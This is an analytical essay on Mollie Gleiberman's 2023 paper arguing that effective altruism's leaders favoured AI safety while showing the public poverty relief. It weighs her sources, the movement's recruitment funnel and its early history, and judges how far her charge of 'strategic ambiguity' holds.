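# Mollie Gleiberman's critique of effective altruism's strategic ambiguity

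## The paper and its claim that effective altruism speaks to two audiences

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement that tries to find out how to benefit others as much as possible and to act on the findings. The general public knows it mainly as a campaign for donating to well-tested charities that help the global poor. Mollie Gleiberman, a PhD student at the University of Antwerp's Institute of Development Policy, challenged that picture in an April 2023 discussion paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*. She argues that the movement's leaders had prioritized existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential) from the beginning, especially AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. In her account, they showed newcomers the campaign against poverty, and vague phrases such as "doing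 good" allowed the two projects to share a name.

The paper is number 2023.01 in the institute's series of peer-reviewed discussion papers. Two anonymous reviewers commented on it, and Gleiberman presents it as one chapter from a book-length study of the movement. Web searches under her name found neither that study nor any other publication after April 2023. The University of Antwerp's *Doctoral research* page, which records completed theses up to June 2026, still lists her thesis, *Predict and control*, as ongoing, with Nadia Molenaers as supervisor. Her earlier work includes *Decolonization* (2021), on what decolonisation would mean for the institute, where she was also a research and teaching assistant. She published a companion to the discussion paper in the same month. *Effective Altruism* (2023), subtitled *Doing transhumanism better*, traces the AI agenda to transhumanism, the movement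 for using technology to transcend human biological limits.

### The movement and its organisations

Gleiberman begins the movement's history with two organisations. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell in New York in 2007 to rank charities by the number of lives they save or improve per dollar. The same year, Toby Ord, a philosophy student at Oxford, proposed Giving What We Can on Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Ord formally relaunched it in 2009 with another Oxford student, William MacAskill. Members pledged to give at least a tenth of their income to whichever organisations could best use it to fight poverty in developing countries.

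MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011 to advise people on careers. The name refers to the average time a person spends at work over a lifetime, according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023). In February 2012, Ord, MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson founded the Centre for Effective Altruism as an umbrella organization for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and "effective altruism" became the movement's official name. When Gleiberman wrote, the Centre ran the movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, published its handbook, chose who attended its largest conferences and supported hundreds of university groups.

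Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project GiveWell launched in 2011 to look for riskier giving that might do more good. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

The moral argument that most outsiders associate with effective altruism dates from 1972, when the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine passing a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin your shoes but do you no other harm, and nearly everyone agrees that you must do it, because a child's life is worth more than a pair of shoes. Children in poor countries also die for lack of help that would cost about as much as the shoes, and aid organisations can deliver it. If everyone has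 equal moral worth, Singer reasoned, then "we cannot discriminate against someone merely because he is far away from us". He concluded that people who can afford to give have the same duty to the distant child as to the one in the pond.

The older picture of the movement still appeared after Gleiberman's paper. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a discussion of a 2023 collection of critical essays, opens by describing effective altruists as people who try to persuade the globally wealthy to donate a share of their income to the most effective charities. It also traces the movement's origin to GiveWell and Giving What We Can, with an initial focus on humans now alive. Gleiberman accepts the dates and names in this account but disputes what the founders wanted.

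### The thesis, in a weaker and a stronger form

Gleiberman's central distinction is between public-facing effective altruism, the version in popular books, newspaper columns and talks, and core effective altruism, the priorities of leaders, funders and highly engaged members. She calls people who think the public-facing version is what the movement is about "grassroots effective altruists". She argues that the movement did not drift from its original priorities and that its leaders only changed how openly they spoke about them. Journalists who covered MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* mostly disagreed, describing a charity movement that discovered AI and lost its way.

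Gleiberman makes this claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In the abstract, she writes that the AI agenda was present from the movement's inception, "hidden in plain sight". In her conclusions, she writes that the founders and core leaders *prioritised* that agenda from the inception and considered poverty relief merely a first step in converting recruits. But the agenda could have been present from the start without being the top priority, and leaders who ranked it first could still have valued other causes for their own sake. Evidence that Ord or MacAskill discussed existential risk before 2012 therefore establishes only the weaker claim.

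Gleiberman alleges that leaders sorted their material by audience "in plain sight" and could count on most outsiders to read only the material for one audience. An academic who assumed that the movement was about poverty would find plenty of articles about malaria nets and stop looking. Gleiberman can't be alleging secrecy in the ordinary sense, because nearly everything she quotes was on public web pages and none of it came from documents leaked to her.

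Gleiberman concedes that everyone working in the movement "sincerely believes that they are doing good", and that those who embrace longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, do so from genuine conviction. This rules out the cruder reading that the leaders were frauds. Her main charge still stands because it concerns candour about priorities, and someone who truly wants to save the world may still choose a phrase because listeners will misunderstand it.

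### How one phrase can serve two projects

Gleiberman takes her general concept, *tactical polyvalence*, from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault. He used the term for "reutilizations of identical formulas for contrary objectives", in which the same words serve opposing strategies. She illustrates this with an example from Jessica Whyte's work on human rights. When a government speaks of protecting women and children, it may mean sheltering families who flee a war or carrying out the bombing that forces them to leave.

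She then distinguishes two ways of getting this effect. In *frame appropriation*, speakers adopt an established way of describing an issue but redefine it from within to mean something else specific. A *glittering generality*, a term she takes from Alfred and Elizabeth Lee's 1939 study of propaganda, is a vague, approving phrase whose meaning the listener fills in. "Tackling the world's most pressing problems" is one, since nobody opposes it and what it commits the speaker to is unclear until the speaker names the problems. Glittering generalities give the speaker more deniability, because someone caught appropriating a frame has said something misleading, while someone who used a glittering generality can reply that "good" never meant malaria nets in particular.

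Gleiberman admits that glittering generalities and frame appropriation overlap in practice, and her evidence supports this. She says she will concentrate on glittering generalities, yet she gives each phrase a definite second meaning for insiders, which is how she had described frame appropriation. She lists these pairs of meanings in a table. Four of its rows, shortened, are as follows.

| Phrase | Public-facing reading | Core reading |
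|---|---|---|
| Cause neutrality | Fund trachoma operations before guide dogs | Fund AI safety before GiveWell's charities |
| Doing good | Support organisations that directly help the poor | Support members of the movement in their effort to save the world |
| The most pressing problems | Poverty, preventable disease, factory farming | Unsafe AI and biotechnology, technological stagnation |
| The most effective charities | GiveWell's recommendations | AI safety groups, technology-policy think tanks, building the movement |

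The row on impartiality shows the mechanism best, because one can follow the argument from one column into the other:

1. All people have equal moral worth.
2. Distance in space does not reduce that worth, so a child in sub-Saharan Africa counts as much as a child in the pond.
3. Distance in time does not reduce it either, so a person born a million years from now counts as much as one alive today.
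4. The future may hold vastly more people than the present, and they have no vote and no voice in today's institutions.
5. Someone who wants to help impartially should therefore put future people first.

A reader of the public-facing material stops at the second step and gives to a malaria charity. Core members go on to the fifth and fund work on existential risk. Both describe their choices as impartial. Gleiberman calls such shared vocabulary a *credibility bridge*. Listeners who have accepted the early steps see the later ones as more of the same. This is part of her account of recruitment, in which many people join through an interest in poverty and a few end up focused on AI.

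But the *word* probably doesn't change its meaning on the way. "Everyone counts equally" can mean the same thing at every step, while the later steps add the premises that people who may never exist have claims on us and that we can predictably affect how their lives go. Philosophers openly dispute both premises. The movement also didn't invent the extension to future people. In her companion paper, Gleiberman herself cites the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who in 1973 called it "temporally parochial" to deny future generations equal value. So the impartiality row mostly shows that a speaker who has reached the fifth step can present the second as if the argument ended there. Leaving out the later steps may still mislead, and may be strategic, but it doesn't give the word a double meaning.

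The phrase "evidence and reason" better supports Gleiberman's argument. The Centre for Effective Altruism defined the movement's project as "using evidence and reason to figure out how to benefit others". In public-facing material, evidence meant above all randomised controlled trials, in which researchers give a treatment to some people or villages chosen at random and compare them with the rest. Core discussions rely more on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a research grant cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people by one in a million. Its expected value is 8,000 lives, far more than a grant of ordinary size could save by buying malaria nets. That result depends on the "one in a million" figure, which has to be a judgement because no trial can measure it. A donor who came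 for the trials and hears such an estimate called "evidence" has reason to feel that the standard has changed.

### What she read and how she chose it

Gleiberman spent four years observing the movement's online spaces without taking part, opening forum accounts or entering private channels. From more than 12,000 collected texts she selected 4,836 for analysis, most of them written between 2006 and 2022. About a quarter came from three forums: 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to reasoning and AI, and 106 from Felicifia, defunct since 2014. The rest came from over 233 organisations and the personal sites of about 90 influential members, and included tax forms, grant databases, podcasts and recordings of meetings. She also compared archived versions of web pages to see how mission statements changed, and followed grants from funder to recipient.

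Gleiberman conducted no interviews, reasoning that the Centre coached members on talking to journalists and researchers, so interviews would probably yield less candid answers than the forums did. She occasionally wrote to organisations to check facts. When she asked the Centre in October 2022 to confirm two property purchases, it asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying. She got the title deeds from the public land registry.

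This design is good for establishing who wrote what and when, but poor for establishing how common a view was. One dated post is enough to show that a particular leader held a view in a particular year, and Gleiberman's reference list lets readers check the context. She started from web searches and followed links from there. On the forums, she favoured posts by leaders and core members, posts that moderators recommended, and posts about outreach and how to communicate effective altruism. A sample gathered that way will contain many discussions of the movement's image, regardless of how much attention the movement gave the subject. She does not report how many of the 4,836 texts she read support her interpretation and how many count against it, and the total can't be used to calculate how common a view was in the movement.

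There is also a tension in how she treats the forums. She prefers them to interviews because people speak more freely there, yet she remarks in a footnote that effective altruism is "performed" in those spaces as well as discussed. Members may exaggerate their seriousness about AI when writing for other members, just as they may play it down in front of a journalist. She relies largely on articles by journalists and academics to show what outsiders understood. These articles are fair evidence of what those two groups understood, but weaker evidence about the people who took the giving pledge.

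### Four claims inside the charge

"Strategic ambiguity" is a compound accusation, and a quotation that supports one piece of it may do nothing for the others. It comes apart into four claims:

1. Speakers meant something narrower than they said. A leader who said "the most pressing problems" and had AI in mind fits this; one who was still undecided between causes does not.
2. They knew that the audience heard something else. A misunderstanding that took the speaker by surprise is only a misunderstanding.
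3. They chose the wording for that reason. A writer might use malaria nets as the example simply because nets are easy to explain and the evidence for them is strong.
4. This was the movement's policy. A blogger who advises others to keep quiet about AI has shown what one blogger thinks. A training guide or a recruitment plan with the same advice would show more.

The third will be the hardest to prove, because broad wording has an innocent explanation. A project that sets out to compare causes can't say in its definition which cause is best. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, defends the definition "the project of trying to find the best ways of helping others", and holds that everyone should share the goals behind it, even if they disagree about how to carry them out. On Gleiberman's view, that definition is a pure example of a glittering generality. To decide between her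 reading and his, one needs to know what the people who used such wording said to each other about why they used it.

Sebo (2024) asks a related question, whether effective altruism is "esoteric", and also treats it as a question of fact. He hypothesises that it partly is, because people who aim to do the most good often have to pursue other, more immediate aims along the way. They can do so completely openly, so an indirect strategy alone does not establish the second or third claim.

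### Who counts as the movement

The claim about policy depends on whose policy it would be. Gleiberman defines effective altruism as, in essence, what its creators and the leaders of its major organisations say it is. On this definition, a donor who gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities and calls herself an effective altruist is a grassroots member who has mistaken the public-facing version for the whole, so she does not count against the thesis.

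Put like that, the argument looks circular. If leaders define the movement and leaders favour AI safety, then the movement is about AI safety, however many members care more about poverty. Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, instead asks which philosophical commitments a person must accept to count as an effective altruist. Under a test like that, the malaria donor may qualify as fully as any founder.

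Gleiberman anticipates the objection that the movement contains disagreement. She grants that it does, even among its leaders, but answers that certain perspectives keep winning. A small circle founded the movement, directs its main organisations and influences who gets funded. That circle can set priorities through the Centre's hold on the forum, the handbook and the conferences. Gleiberman also checks what leaders say against what funders pay for. Around 2016 and 2017, members complained that the leading organisations were dictating priorities. She argues that they were assuming a grassroots movement that had never existed, and adds that many of them seem to have drifted away since 2018.

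This is a reasonable defence of studying the leaders. The malaria donor's beliefs may be a result of what the leaders said in public, but they don't show whether the leaders privately held a different priority. The definition causes trouble only when Gleiberman moves from what the leaders wanted to what effective altruism is, as she does when she calls the movement that academics write about "a mirage".

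She also uses "core" inconsistently, sometimes defining it by position (leaders, funders, the highly engaged) and sometimes by belief. She acknowledges that some deeply involved members are fully aware of the turn to AI and still put the global poor first, so they belong to the core by position but not by belief. GiveWell is similarly hard to classify, since she describes it in her history as one of the two organisations from which the movement grew but lists it in her appendix under effective giving.

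## What members and organisations wrote about public image and recruitment

In June 2011, eight months before the Centre for Effective Altruism existed, a high-school student on Felicifia commented on High Impact Careers, the project that became 80,000 Hours. The student wrote that its people always seemed to talk about "lives saved" and never mentioned anything else to donate to. A user called Utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that this was exactly right. The user wrote that the project's people should talk about saving lives in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). The project could direct resources to reducing that risk, the user added, if an excellent opportunity came up later.

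Gleiberman withholds the names of both. She accepts Utilitymonster's claim to leadership because Ord, MacAskill and other early figures posted on the same forum and never questioned it. Of everything she quotes, this post best fits her thesis, because someone with a position in a founding organisation recommends telling the public one thing and committed members another. But the writer was approving of how another project behaved, and Gleiberman quotes no reply from MacAskill or Todd, who ran that project. Utilitymonster also estimated that only 10 to 15% of Giving What We Can's general members took a strong interest in existential risk. If that was right, the great majority of people who had pledged were not using poverty as a cover for existential risk.

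### Advice to lead with poverty

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In 2013 he wrote that he regarded the parts of effective altruism not concerned with existential risk "as being important only insofar as they raise visibility" and draw people into "the actual plot".

Gleiberman quotes this accurately and presents it as an admission. Yudkowsky wrote it in a public comment on LessWrong, under Ben Kuhn's *A critique of effective altruism* (2013). Kuhn, who ran a student group at Harvard, complained that members gave to GiveWell's top charities, which all worked in global health, merely because that field had enough data to draw useful conclusions. He thought that preventing existential risk, promoting vegetarianism or opening borders might do more good. Yudkowsky went further, arguing that the distribution of malaria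 nets was unlikely to be the critical event of our time when seen from 100 million years later. One reader called this "a terrible argument", and another doubted that anyone could predict effects so far ahead.

So Yudkowsky was ranking causes in the open, and he wasn't advising anyone on what to tell the public. He also treated the movement's focus on poverty as a fault to criticise, which would be a strange complaint about a movement that already put AI first. (He did write of taking that focus "at face value", so he may have suspected that it was partly for show.)

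In August 2015, Yudkowsky wrote in a Facebook reply to Rob Wiblin, the Centre's executive director from 2013 to 2015, that existential risk could not be the public face of effective altruism, and neither could Open Philanthropy or animal charities. He said that only "sending money to Africa" was "immediately comprehensible as Good", and that the movement needed something that obvious to make up for how badly its other ideas came across.

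Scott Alexander agreed a month later on his blog *Slate Star Codex*, which had many readers in the movement. He counted himself among the supporters of AI risk charities and wrote that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces", though a popular public blog was an odd place to propose this. In 2012, writing for newcomers on the 80,000 Hours site, he had equated buying an $800 laptop with letting one African child die. Together the texts are suggestive, but they are three years apart, and the later one doesn't establish what he was holding back in 2012.

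Jonas Vollmer had helped to found and lead several effective altruist organisations in Switzerland and Germany, including Raising for Effective Giving. In 2018, someone asked about that organisation in the movement's public Facebook group. Vollmer replied that it prioritised the long-term future and that it was "just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". He was acknowledging that the organisation's appeals to donors differed from its priority because of how donors responded. His comment is not evidence that donors' money went anywhere other than to the charities they had chosen.

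Other members valued poverty work partly for the good reputation it gave them. Chris Leong wrote in 2017 that successes against poverty would "help establish our credibility", and a forum user in 2022 called the cause an "unobjectionable gateway drug". Gleiberman reports that Oliver Habryka, a manager of one of the movement's grant funds, continued to support such causes only to preserve the public's perception. But in the comment she quotes, his "primary reason" was that dropping those causes would violate "implicit promises that the EA community has made", which is a concern about more than image. If anything, the comment supports her critique in another way, because Habryka concedes that the movement's public presentation had led outsiders to expect that support.

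### Members who objected

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, an article based on Gleiberman's research, describes remarks like these as "guidance" to promote the public cause and keep quiet about the core one. That overstates what the remarks show, since members argued about the advice for years and much of the evidence for the practice comes from people who disliked it.

Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI, reported Yudkowsky's view in a 2016 blog comment and added that he wasn't sure he agreed. He asked whether a Facebook group with 9,158 members was part of the "public face", where people should discuss only parasitic worms and cash grants. He thought it might be better to attract people who could take strange ideas seriously, and suggested talking more about subjects between malaria nets and AI, such as biosecurity.

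Ozy Brennan, a well-known blogger in the movement, wanted members to drop the tactic altogether. "Just say what you think the best cause area or charity or career is", Brennan wrote in 2017. In the same post, Brennan complained that much introductory material used poverty examples even when its writers, whom Brennan knew, donated only to MIRI. This complaint is better evidence than the recommendation because it describes what people had done. It would be stronger if Brennan had named the writers or indicated how many there were.

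Jan Kulveit, who later led a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, joined effective altruism in 2016. Most of the public material he saw then was about poverty, so he went to a conference in Oxford to find out what the movement's leading people thought. He concluded that most of them considered the far future the most promising area. Kulveit found their reasoning sound and was "quite happy" with it, but the difference between their views and the public material made him uneasy. In 2018 he wrote that, "with some exaggeration", the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church", with easily digestible ideas on the outside and very different ones further in.

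People inside the movement also used the phrase "bait-and-switch". Sam Hilton, who had worked as a community builder, reported in 2020 that he had met people who were concerned that organisers had invited them to explore how to do good while already knowing the answer. In 2017 an anonymous former employee of one organisation recalled hearing people say, with a wink, that poverty was what "we do to get people in the door". Bensinger himself had collected and published that complaint.

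A forum user named Jeremy came to effective altruism for GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept the case for working on existential risk and "never felt duped". He considered cause neutrality, the principle of choosing problems by expected benefit, a central part of effective altruism and thought it led naturally to less conventional ideas. His account shows that not everyone felt tricked by recruitment, but it can't show how many did, because people who feel tricked tend to leave and are no longer there to comment.

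Members don't usually argue against a practice nobody follows, so Brennan's and Kulveit's objections are decent evidence that many introductory writers stressed poverty while preferring other causes. But they don't show that anyone tried to make this a policy or had the authority to. Those who wanted to play down AI also didn't always get their way. Michael Townsend, a former researcher at Giving What We Can, came to effective altruism through global health and later found the case for AI risk convincing. He still worried that AI safety would alienate people, and opposed 80,000 Hours' decision to focus explicitly on longtermism. The organisation went ahead, and he now thinks he was wrong about much of this.

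### How the funnel works

The Centre's own documents are a better guide to policy than blog posts. In 2018 it described recruitment as a funnel, an idea from marketing, and in 2019 it set out the levels of involvement as a series of rings. From the outside in, they are:

- **Audience:** members of the public with an interest in the movement's mainstream ideas.
- **Followers:** people who have had some contact with it and understand the basic principles.
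- **Participants:** people who use its research when they give, and who have often taken the Giving What We Can pledge.
- **Contributors:** people who also attend conferences, post on the forum, take internships or run local groups.
- **Core:** people with expert knowledge of the main ideas who act on them, chiefly through their careers.
- **Leadership:** people who run the major organisations or lead the movement's thinking.

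People who hear of effective altruism enter at the wide end of the funnel, then go deeper, stay put or leave. The Centre called leaving "leakage". Organisers can use the model to work out where they lose people and which step deserves their effort. In 2018 the Centre was working mostly on moving people from contributor to core. A 2019 guide for local groups advised that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone on by one stage. By 2021 Todd was worried about the wide end, and wrote that without more newcomers the supply of moderately engaged people would run out and the highly engaged group would stop growing.

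None of this requires deceiving anybody. A political party also hopes that some voters will become members and some members will stand for office. Organisers deceive people when they withhold something that a person at an early stage would want to know before going on. The Centre did not define its core by cause, since someone who built a career on malaria research could meet the description. The funnel with poverty at the top and AI at the bottom is Gleiberman's, though she had good reason to draw it that way, because the write-up of the movement's 2017 survey matches causes to levels in the same way.

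Gleiberman gives less evidence for her account of the Centre's motive. She writes that the Centre aimed its early publicity at the top of the funnel to build a broad base of members focused on poverty, who would give the movement legitimacy and supply recruits. She dates this broad outreach to 2013–2016, but the funnel document dates from 2018, and she cites nothing the Centre wrote at the time as evidence of this motive.

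### What the organisations told recruiters

By 2017 the Centre's staff had doubts about mass publicity. Kerry Vaughan, who worked there on building the movement, proposed the *fidelity model* of spreading ideas. He compared mass media to the children's game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes from player to player. He argued that effective altruism contained many connected ideas and that journalists stripped away the nuance. People then described it as earning as much as possible and giving it to GiveWell's charities, or as caring only about interventions backed by randomised trials. He recommended reaching fewer people, through conversation.

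This document partly supports Gleiberman's critique, because it is good evidence that the Centre knew by 2017 what the public had understood. But Vaughan treated that understanding as a failure, and someone who profited from the confusion would have had reason to leave the publicity alone. Gleiberman stresses the other half of his advice, to focus on people likely to absorb the whole message instead of correcting everyone else. Peter Hurford, another prominent member, put the underlying wish more bluntly in 2014, writing in notes on a conversation about marketing that "we want to attract more people, but also people that are more EA". The same notes list subjects that might put outsiders off, including cryonics, insect suffering and artificial general intelligence.

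Some leaders corrected the public's impression of effective altruism in print. MacAskill wrote in a 2019 book chapter that the Centre's understanding of effective altruism was "quite different" from that of many in the general public, and Todd published an article on misconceptions in 2020. Critics may fairly say these corrections came late, after years of columns and talks about malaria nets.

A 2019 guide on EA Hub, a site with resources for the movement's organisers, has a section headed "Preventing 'Bait and Switch'". According to the guide, AI safety and wild animal suffering can provoke scepticism, so talking about poverty and animal welfare is probably easier and may be more compelling. The guide also warns that mentioning only one or two uncontroversial causes "might be misleading", because someone drawn in by well-tested poverty programmes could then arrive at an event about highly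 speculative research.

The guide's writers accept that recruiters may choose what to mention first based on how listeners will react, but they reject leaving the rest out. Gleiberman summarises this as advice to avoid the "perception" of a bait-and-switch, which makes the advice sound more cynical than it is. The warning also suggests that the problem was familiar by then, and it would have helped people more in 2013.

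Explicit advice to use vague wording, the subject of her title, is much scarcer. Yudkowsky, Alexander and Vollmer were discussing which *cause* to put in front, and "sending money to Africa" is not a vague phrase. The 2011 exchange comes closer, because "lives saved" can mean saved from malaria or from extinction. The most direct evidence from a founder is an undated draft in which MacAskill called defining effective altruism "a matter of engineering" and a "tricky balancing act". The definition had to fit what people in the movement did and how its leaders understood it, while giving the concept "as much public value as possible". The draft shows that he was thinking about reception and wanted the definition to be useful to the public, but not that he wanted the public to misread it.

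A later comment by MacAskill, from a 2022 debate over whether to speak of "longtermism" or "existential risk", is franker about tailoring messages. He recommended "a toolkit of memes that we can use depending on what's best in context", but limited it to memes "that we believe". Both terms are openly associated with work on AI, so the comment is weak evidence about whether anyone used work on poverty to hide a focus on AI.

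### Whether leaders disowned evidence

Gleiberman also accuses leaders of revising history by denying that evidence had ever been important. Her first example is a recording of GiveWell's January 2013 board meeting, in which Karnofsky said he had "really never believed" that evidence was the only path to the most good. She takes him to mean that proven interventions had never been part of GiveWell's vision. But he was denying only that evidence was the sole path, and in the same passage he said there had been reasons why GiveWell "focused on proven interventions" at the beginning, and offered to go over them. The remark also can't be a later attempt to revise history, because GiveWell had announced its search for riskier giving in 2011.

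Her second example comes from an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020, in which Todd said that "using evidence and reason" was not part of his own fundamental definition, which was to seek the best ways of helping others by whatever means worked. He added that he was keen on evidence and reason but "wouldn't foreground" them. The Centre had foregrounded them in its official definition, and MacAskill told Vox in 2018 that effective altruists "simply say, 'Here are the facts…'".

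Todd's remark doesn't change what happened earlier, but a newcomer who had read the official definition could reasonably be surprised, and at least one was. In a 2022 forum thread, *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence*, a commenter recalled discovering the movement through The Life You Can Save, which recommends poverty charities, and changing donations accordingly. At an online conference in 2020, the same person found that nearly everyone wanted to talk about AI safety and wild animals, and argued from thought experiments instead of trials. Another member replied that the introductory materials of 2015 had promoted charities with very solid evidence, while the formal definition fitted long shots equally well. This member thought that failing to explain the difference had caused "understandable confusion and anger".

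### Newcomers, veterans and the surveys

In June 2012, in a discussion on Felicifia of giving to the Centre, MacAskill wrote that newcomers usually cared first about animals or the global poor, but that the case for reducing existential risk often won them over once they came across it. Hurford and Tee Barnett similarly found in their write-up of the 2017 survey of the movement that poverty relief usually attracted people first, while AI seemed "more appealing with time and further exposure".

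AI was not the favourite cause of the membership as a whole. *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence* reports that in the movement's 2020 survey, no cause had a higher average rating than global poverty, or a larger share of respondents who placed it at or near the top. The author read this off a graph and gave no percentages. One participant in the discussion had the impression that more involved members had moved further towards longtermism than newcomers. Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, wrote in 2018 that the most involved people "strongly skew" towards the far future and AI. Todd argued in 2020 that new data showed leaders' priorities were representative of the movement's core.

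A 2022 conference in Boston had a more mixed programme than either group's reputation would suggest. A commenter in the same thread counted five talks on global health, six on animal welfare, and four talks and a panel on AI. The count corrected a Twitter claim that exaggerated how far the movement had abandoned development.

Gleiberman's theory predicts a gap between newcomers and veterans, but at least two other processes would also produce one. Members may hear good arguments and change their minds. Lewis explained the skew this way, saying that the most involved people had "better access to the balance of reason". Alternatively, people who disagree may leave. Suppose 100 people join, 80 who favour work on poverty and 20 who favour work on AI. If 50 of the poverty supporters later leave and all the AI supporters stay, the share favouring AI would double from 20% to 40% without anyone changing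 their mind.

All three processes probably operate together. The Centre concentrated on drawing people further into the movement, some members describe being persuaded, and others who resisted the turn to AI seem to have left. Members who were persuaded did not always weigh the arguments. One forum user wrote in 2020 that "all the smart EA people I trust" seemed to favour longtermism, and that this produced "a vague obligation to join in too". To separate the causes, a researcher would have to follow the same people for several years instead of comparing new and old members at one moment. The researcher would also have to record what recruiters told them at the start and ask those who left why they did.

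### How much of the charge the texts support

The charge of strategic ambiguity contains four claims. These texts best support the second, that speakers knew their audience understood something different from what they meant. Utilitymonster knew this in 2011, the Centre's staff knew it by 2017, and MacAskill acknowledged it in print in 2019. The first claim, that speakers had something narrower in mind than they said, is true of Vollmer's fundraising and, if Brennan was right, of a number of unnamed authors. It does not apply to Yudkowsky and Alexander, who preferred AI safety but said so publicly.

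The third claim is that people chose their wording because of the misunderstanding. There is good evidence that some members recommended this, but less that leaders did it. Most of the evidence concerns the choice of poverty as the leading example, so "strategic emphasis" would fit the quotations better than "strategic ambiguity".

The fourth claim is that this was the movement's policy. The Centre had a recruitment policy, and the EA Hub guide endorsed starting with the easier causes. But none of the organisational documents Gleiberman quotes tells recruiters to conceal AI, and the one that addresses the question most directly tells them to mention it.

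## The history and spending behind her account of the turn to AI safety

The journalists who covered MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in 2022 mostly described effective altruism as having drifted from its original purpose. In their account, frugal young people set out to buy bed nets for families in Africa, but utilitarian reasoning led a few of them to focus on the far future, and Silicon Valley money then brought the rest of the movement along. Some dated the turn to when effective altruists discovered Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk.

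Gleiberman thinks this gets the order of events wrong. She argues that the founders knew Bostrom's work before they founded anything, and that around 2016 they merely began discussing it more openly.

A third possibility is that the movement grew out of separate communities. Wikipedia's article on effective altruism describes several that started to converge in the late 2000s. One formed around GiveWell, another around Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and a third around LessWrong, Bostrom's institute and the organisation now called MIRI. If the movement drifted, its founders should have become interested in existential risk late. If Gleiberman is right, they were interested early and gave it top priority. If the communities converged, some founders were interested early and others became interested through them.

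### What the founders were doing before 2012

Ord's connection to Bostrom is the oldest. Both men arrived in Oxford in 2003, and Ord later wrote that he thought Bostrom had introduced him to existential risk on the day they met. By 2004 they were writing together in defence of human enhancement. When Ord proposed Giving What We Can in 2007, he was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Bostrom helped create the group's first logo.

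Gleiberman adds other people who later had influence in the movement:

- **2003:** Pablo Stafforini, later MacAskill's research assistant, founded the Argentine chapter of the World Transhumanist Association.
- **2006:** Jason Matheny argued that preventing human extinction was the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations.
- **2007:** Carl Shulman, who later oversaw a $5 million fund at the Centre for Effective Altruism, posted an agenda on Felicifia that Gleiberman considers virtually identical to longtermism today.
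- **2009:** Wiblin, the Centre's future director, started blogging about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas.
- **2010–2012:** MacAskill included existential risk among the causes when he discussed his organisations on Felicifia and LessWrong.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority.

These dates rule out the usual story that the group drifted into AI safety. One co-founder already worked for Bostrom, so the group did not need a billionaire to introduce it to Bostrom's ideas. But the entries for Stafforini, Matheny and Shulman are weaker evidence about the founders, since those three did not found the Centre.

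Ord credits Matheny with introducing the public-health measures that Ord used to compare poverty charities. Matheny also thought this method favoured preventing extinction. That could mean the poverty work was a first step towards something else, as Gleiberman believes, or that people applied one way of counting lives to two problems and cared about both.

### Beckstead in the press and in his research

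Gleiberman's clearest example is Nick Beckstead, one of the Centre's four founders. In 2010, as a philosophy student at Rutgers University in New Jersey, he started the first American chapter of Giving What We Can with Mark Lee and Tim Campbell. He appeared in the press that year and the next, including on MSNBC, as someone who gave to charities that help poor people far away. He and Lee also told their story to Bolder Giving, a site that profiled generous donors.

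Beckstead was already engaging with Bostrom's concept of existential risk in June 2010, in a comment on GiveWell's blog. The following year he won a competition at Bostrom's institute with part of his unfinished dissertation, on existential risk and how to set global priorities. He completed the dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in 2013, and longtermists now treat it as a founding text. In the acknowledgements, Beckstead (2013) thanks Ord, Lee and Campbell for comments, so the people who had started the poverty chapter with him were also reading his work on the far future.

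He didn't hide that work from people who followed the movement online. *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup*, a record of a 2012 call, lists his interests as population ethics and existential risks and mentions his involvement in the Centre. The next year, an anonymous philanthropist asked him and Shulman what they would do if money were no constraint. They published their answer in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* (Beckstead and Shulman, 2013), largely hoping to interest others in their way of thinking.

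So the general press heard about poverty and the forums heard about the far future, as Gleiberman describes. The reason is less clear, because a reporter who asks about a pledge to fight poverty will get answers about poverty, and a philosopher may spend years on an argument before letting it direct his donations. Gleiberman quotes nothing from Beckstead about what he chose to tell reporters, so the case is good evidence that he had two interests but weak evidence that he used one to conceal the other.

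### Whether MacAskill came round slowly

In *The Case for Longtermism*, an August 2022 essay for the *New York Times*, MacAskill wrote that "it took me a long time to come around to longtermism". He had co-founded an organisation in 2009 that raised money for malaria nets and deworming medicine, and he said the idea of helping unknown future people "initially left me cold". His biggest reservation was that he couldn't see what anyone could do for them. In his book, he said he had tried to write the case that "would have convinced me a decade ago".

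A decade earlier, in 2012, he wrote that new effective altruists often found the arguments for existential risk convincing. Gleiberman treats the later account as revisionism. But the 2012 remark is about other people, and he could have respected the arguments and listed the cause before he made it his own top priority. Longtermism also differs from concern about existential risk, since someone can want to prevent a catastrophe for the sake of people now alive. Scott Alexander made this point in 2022 when he wrote that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

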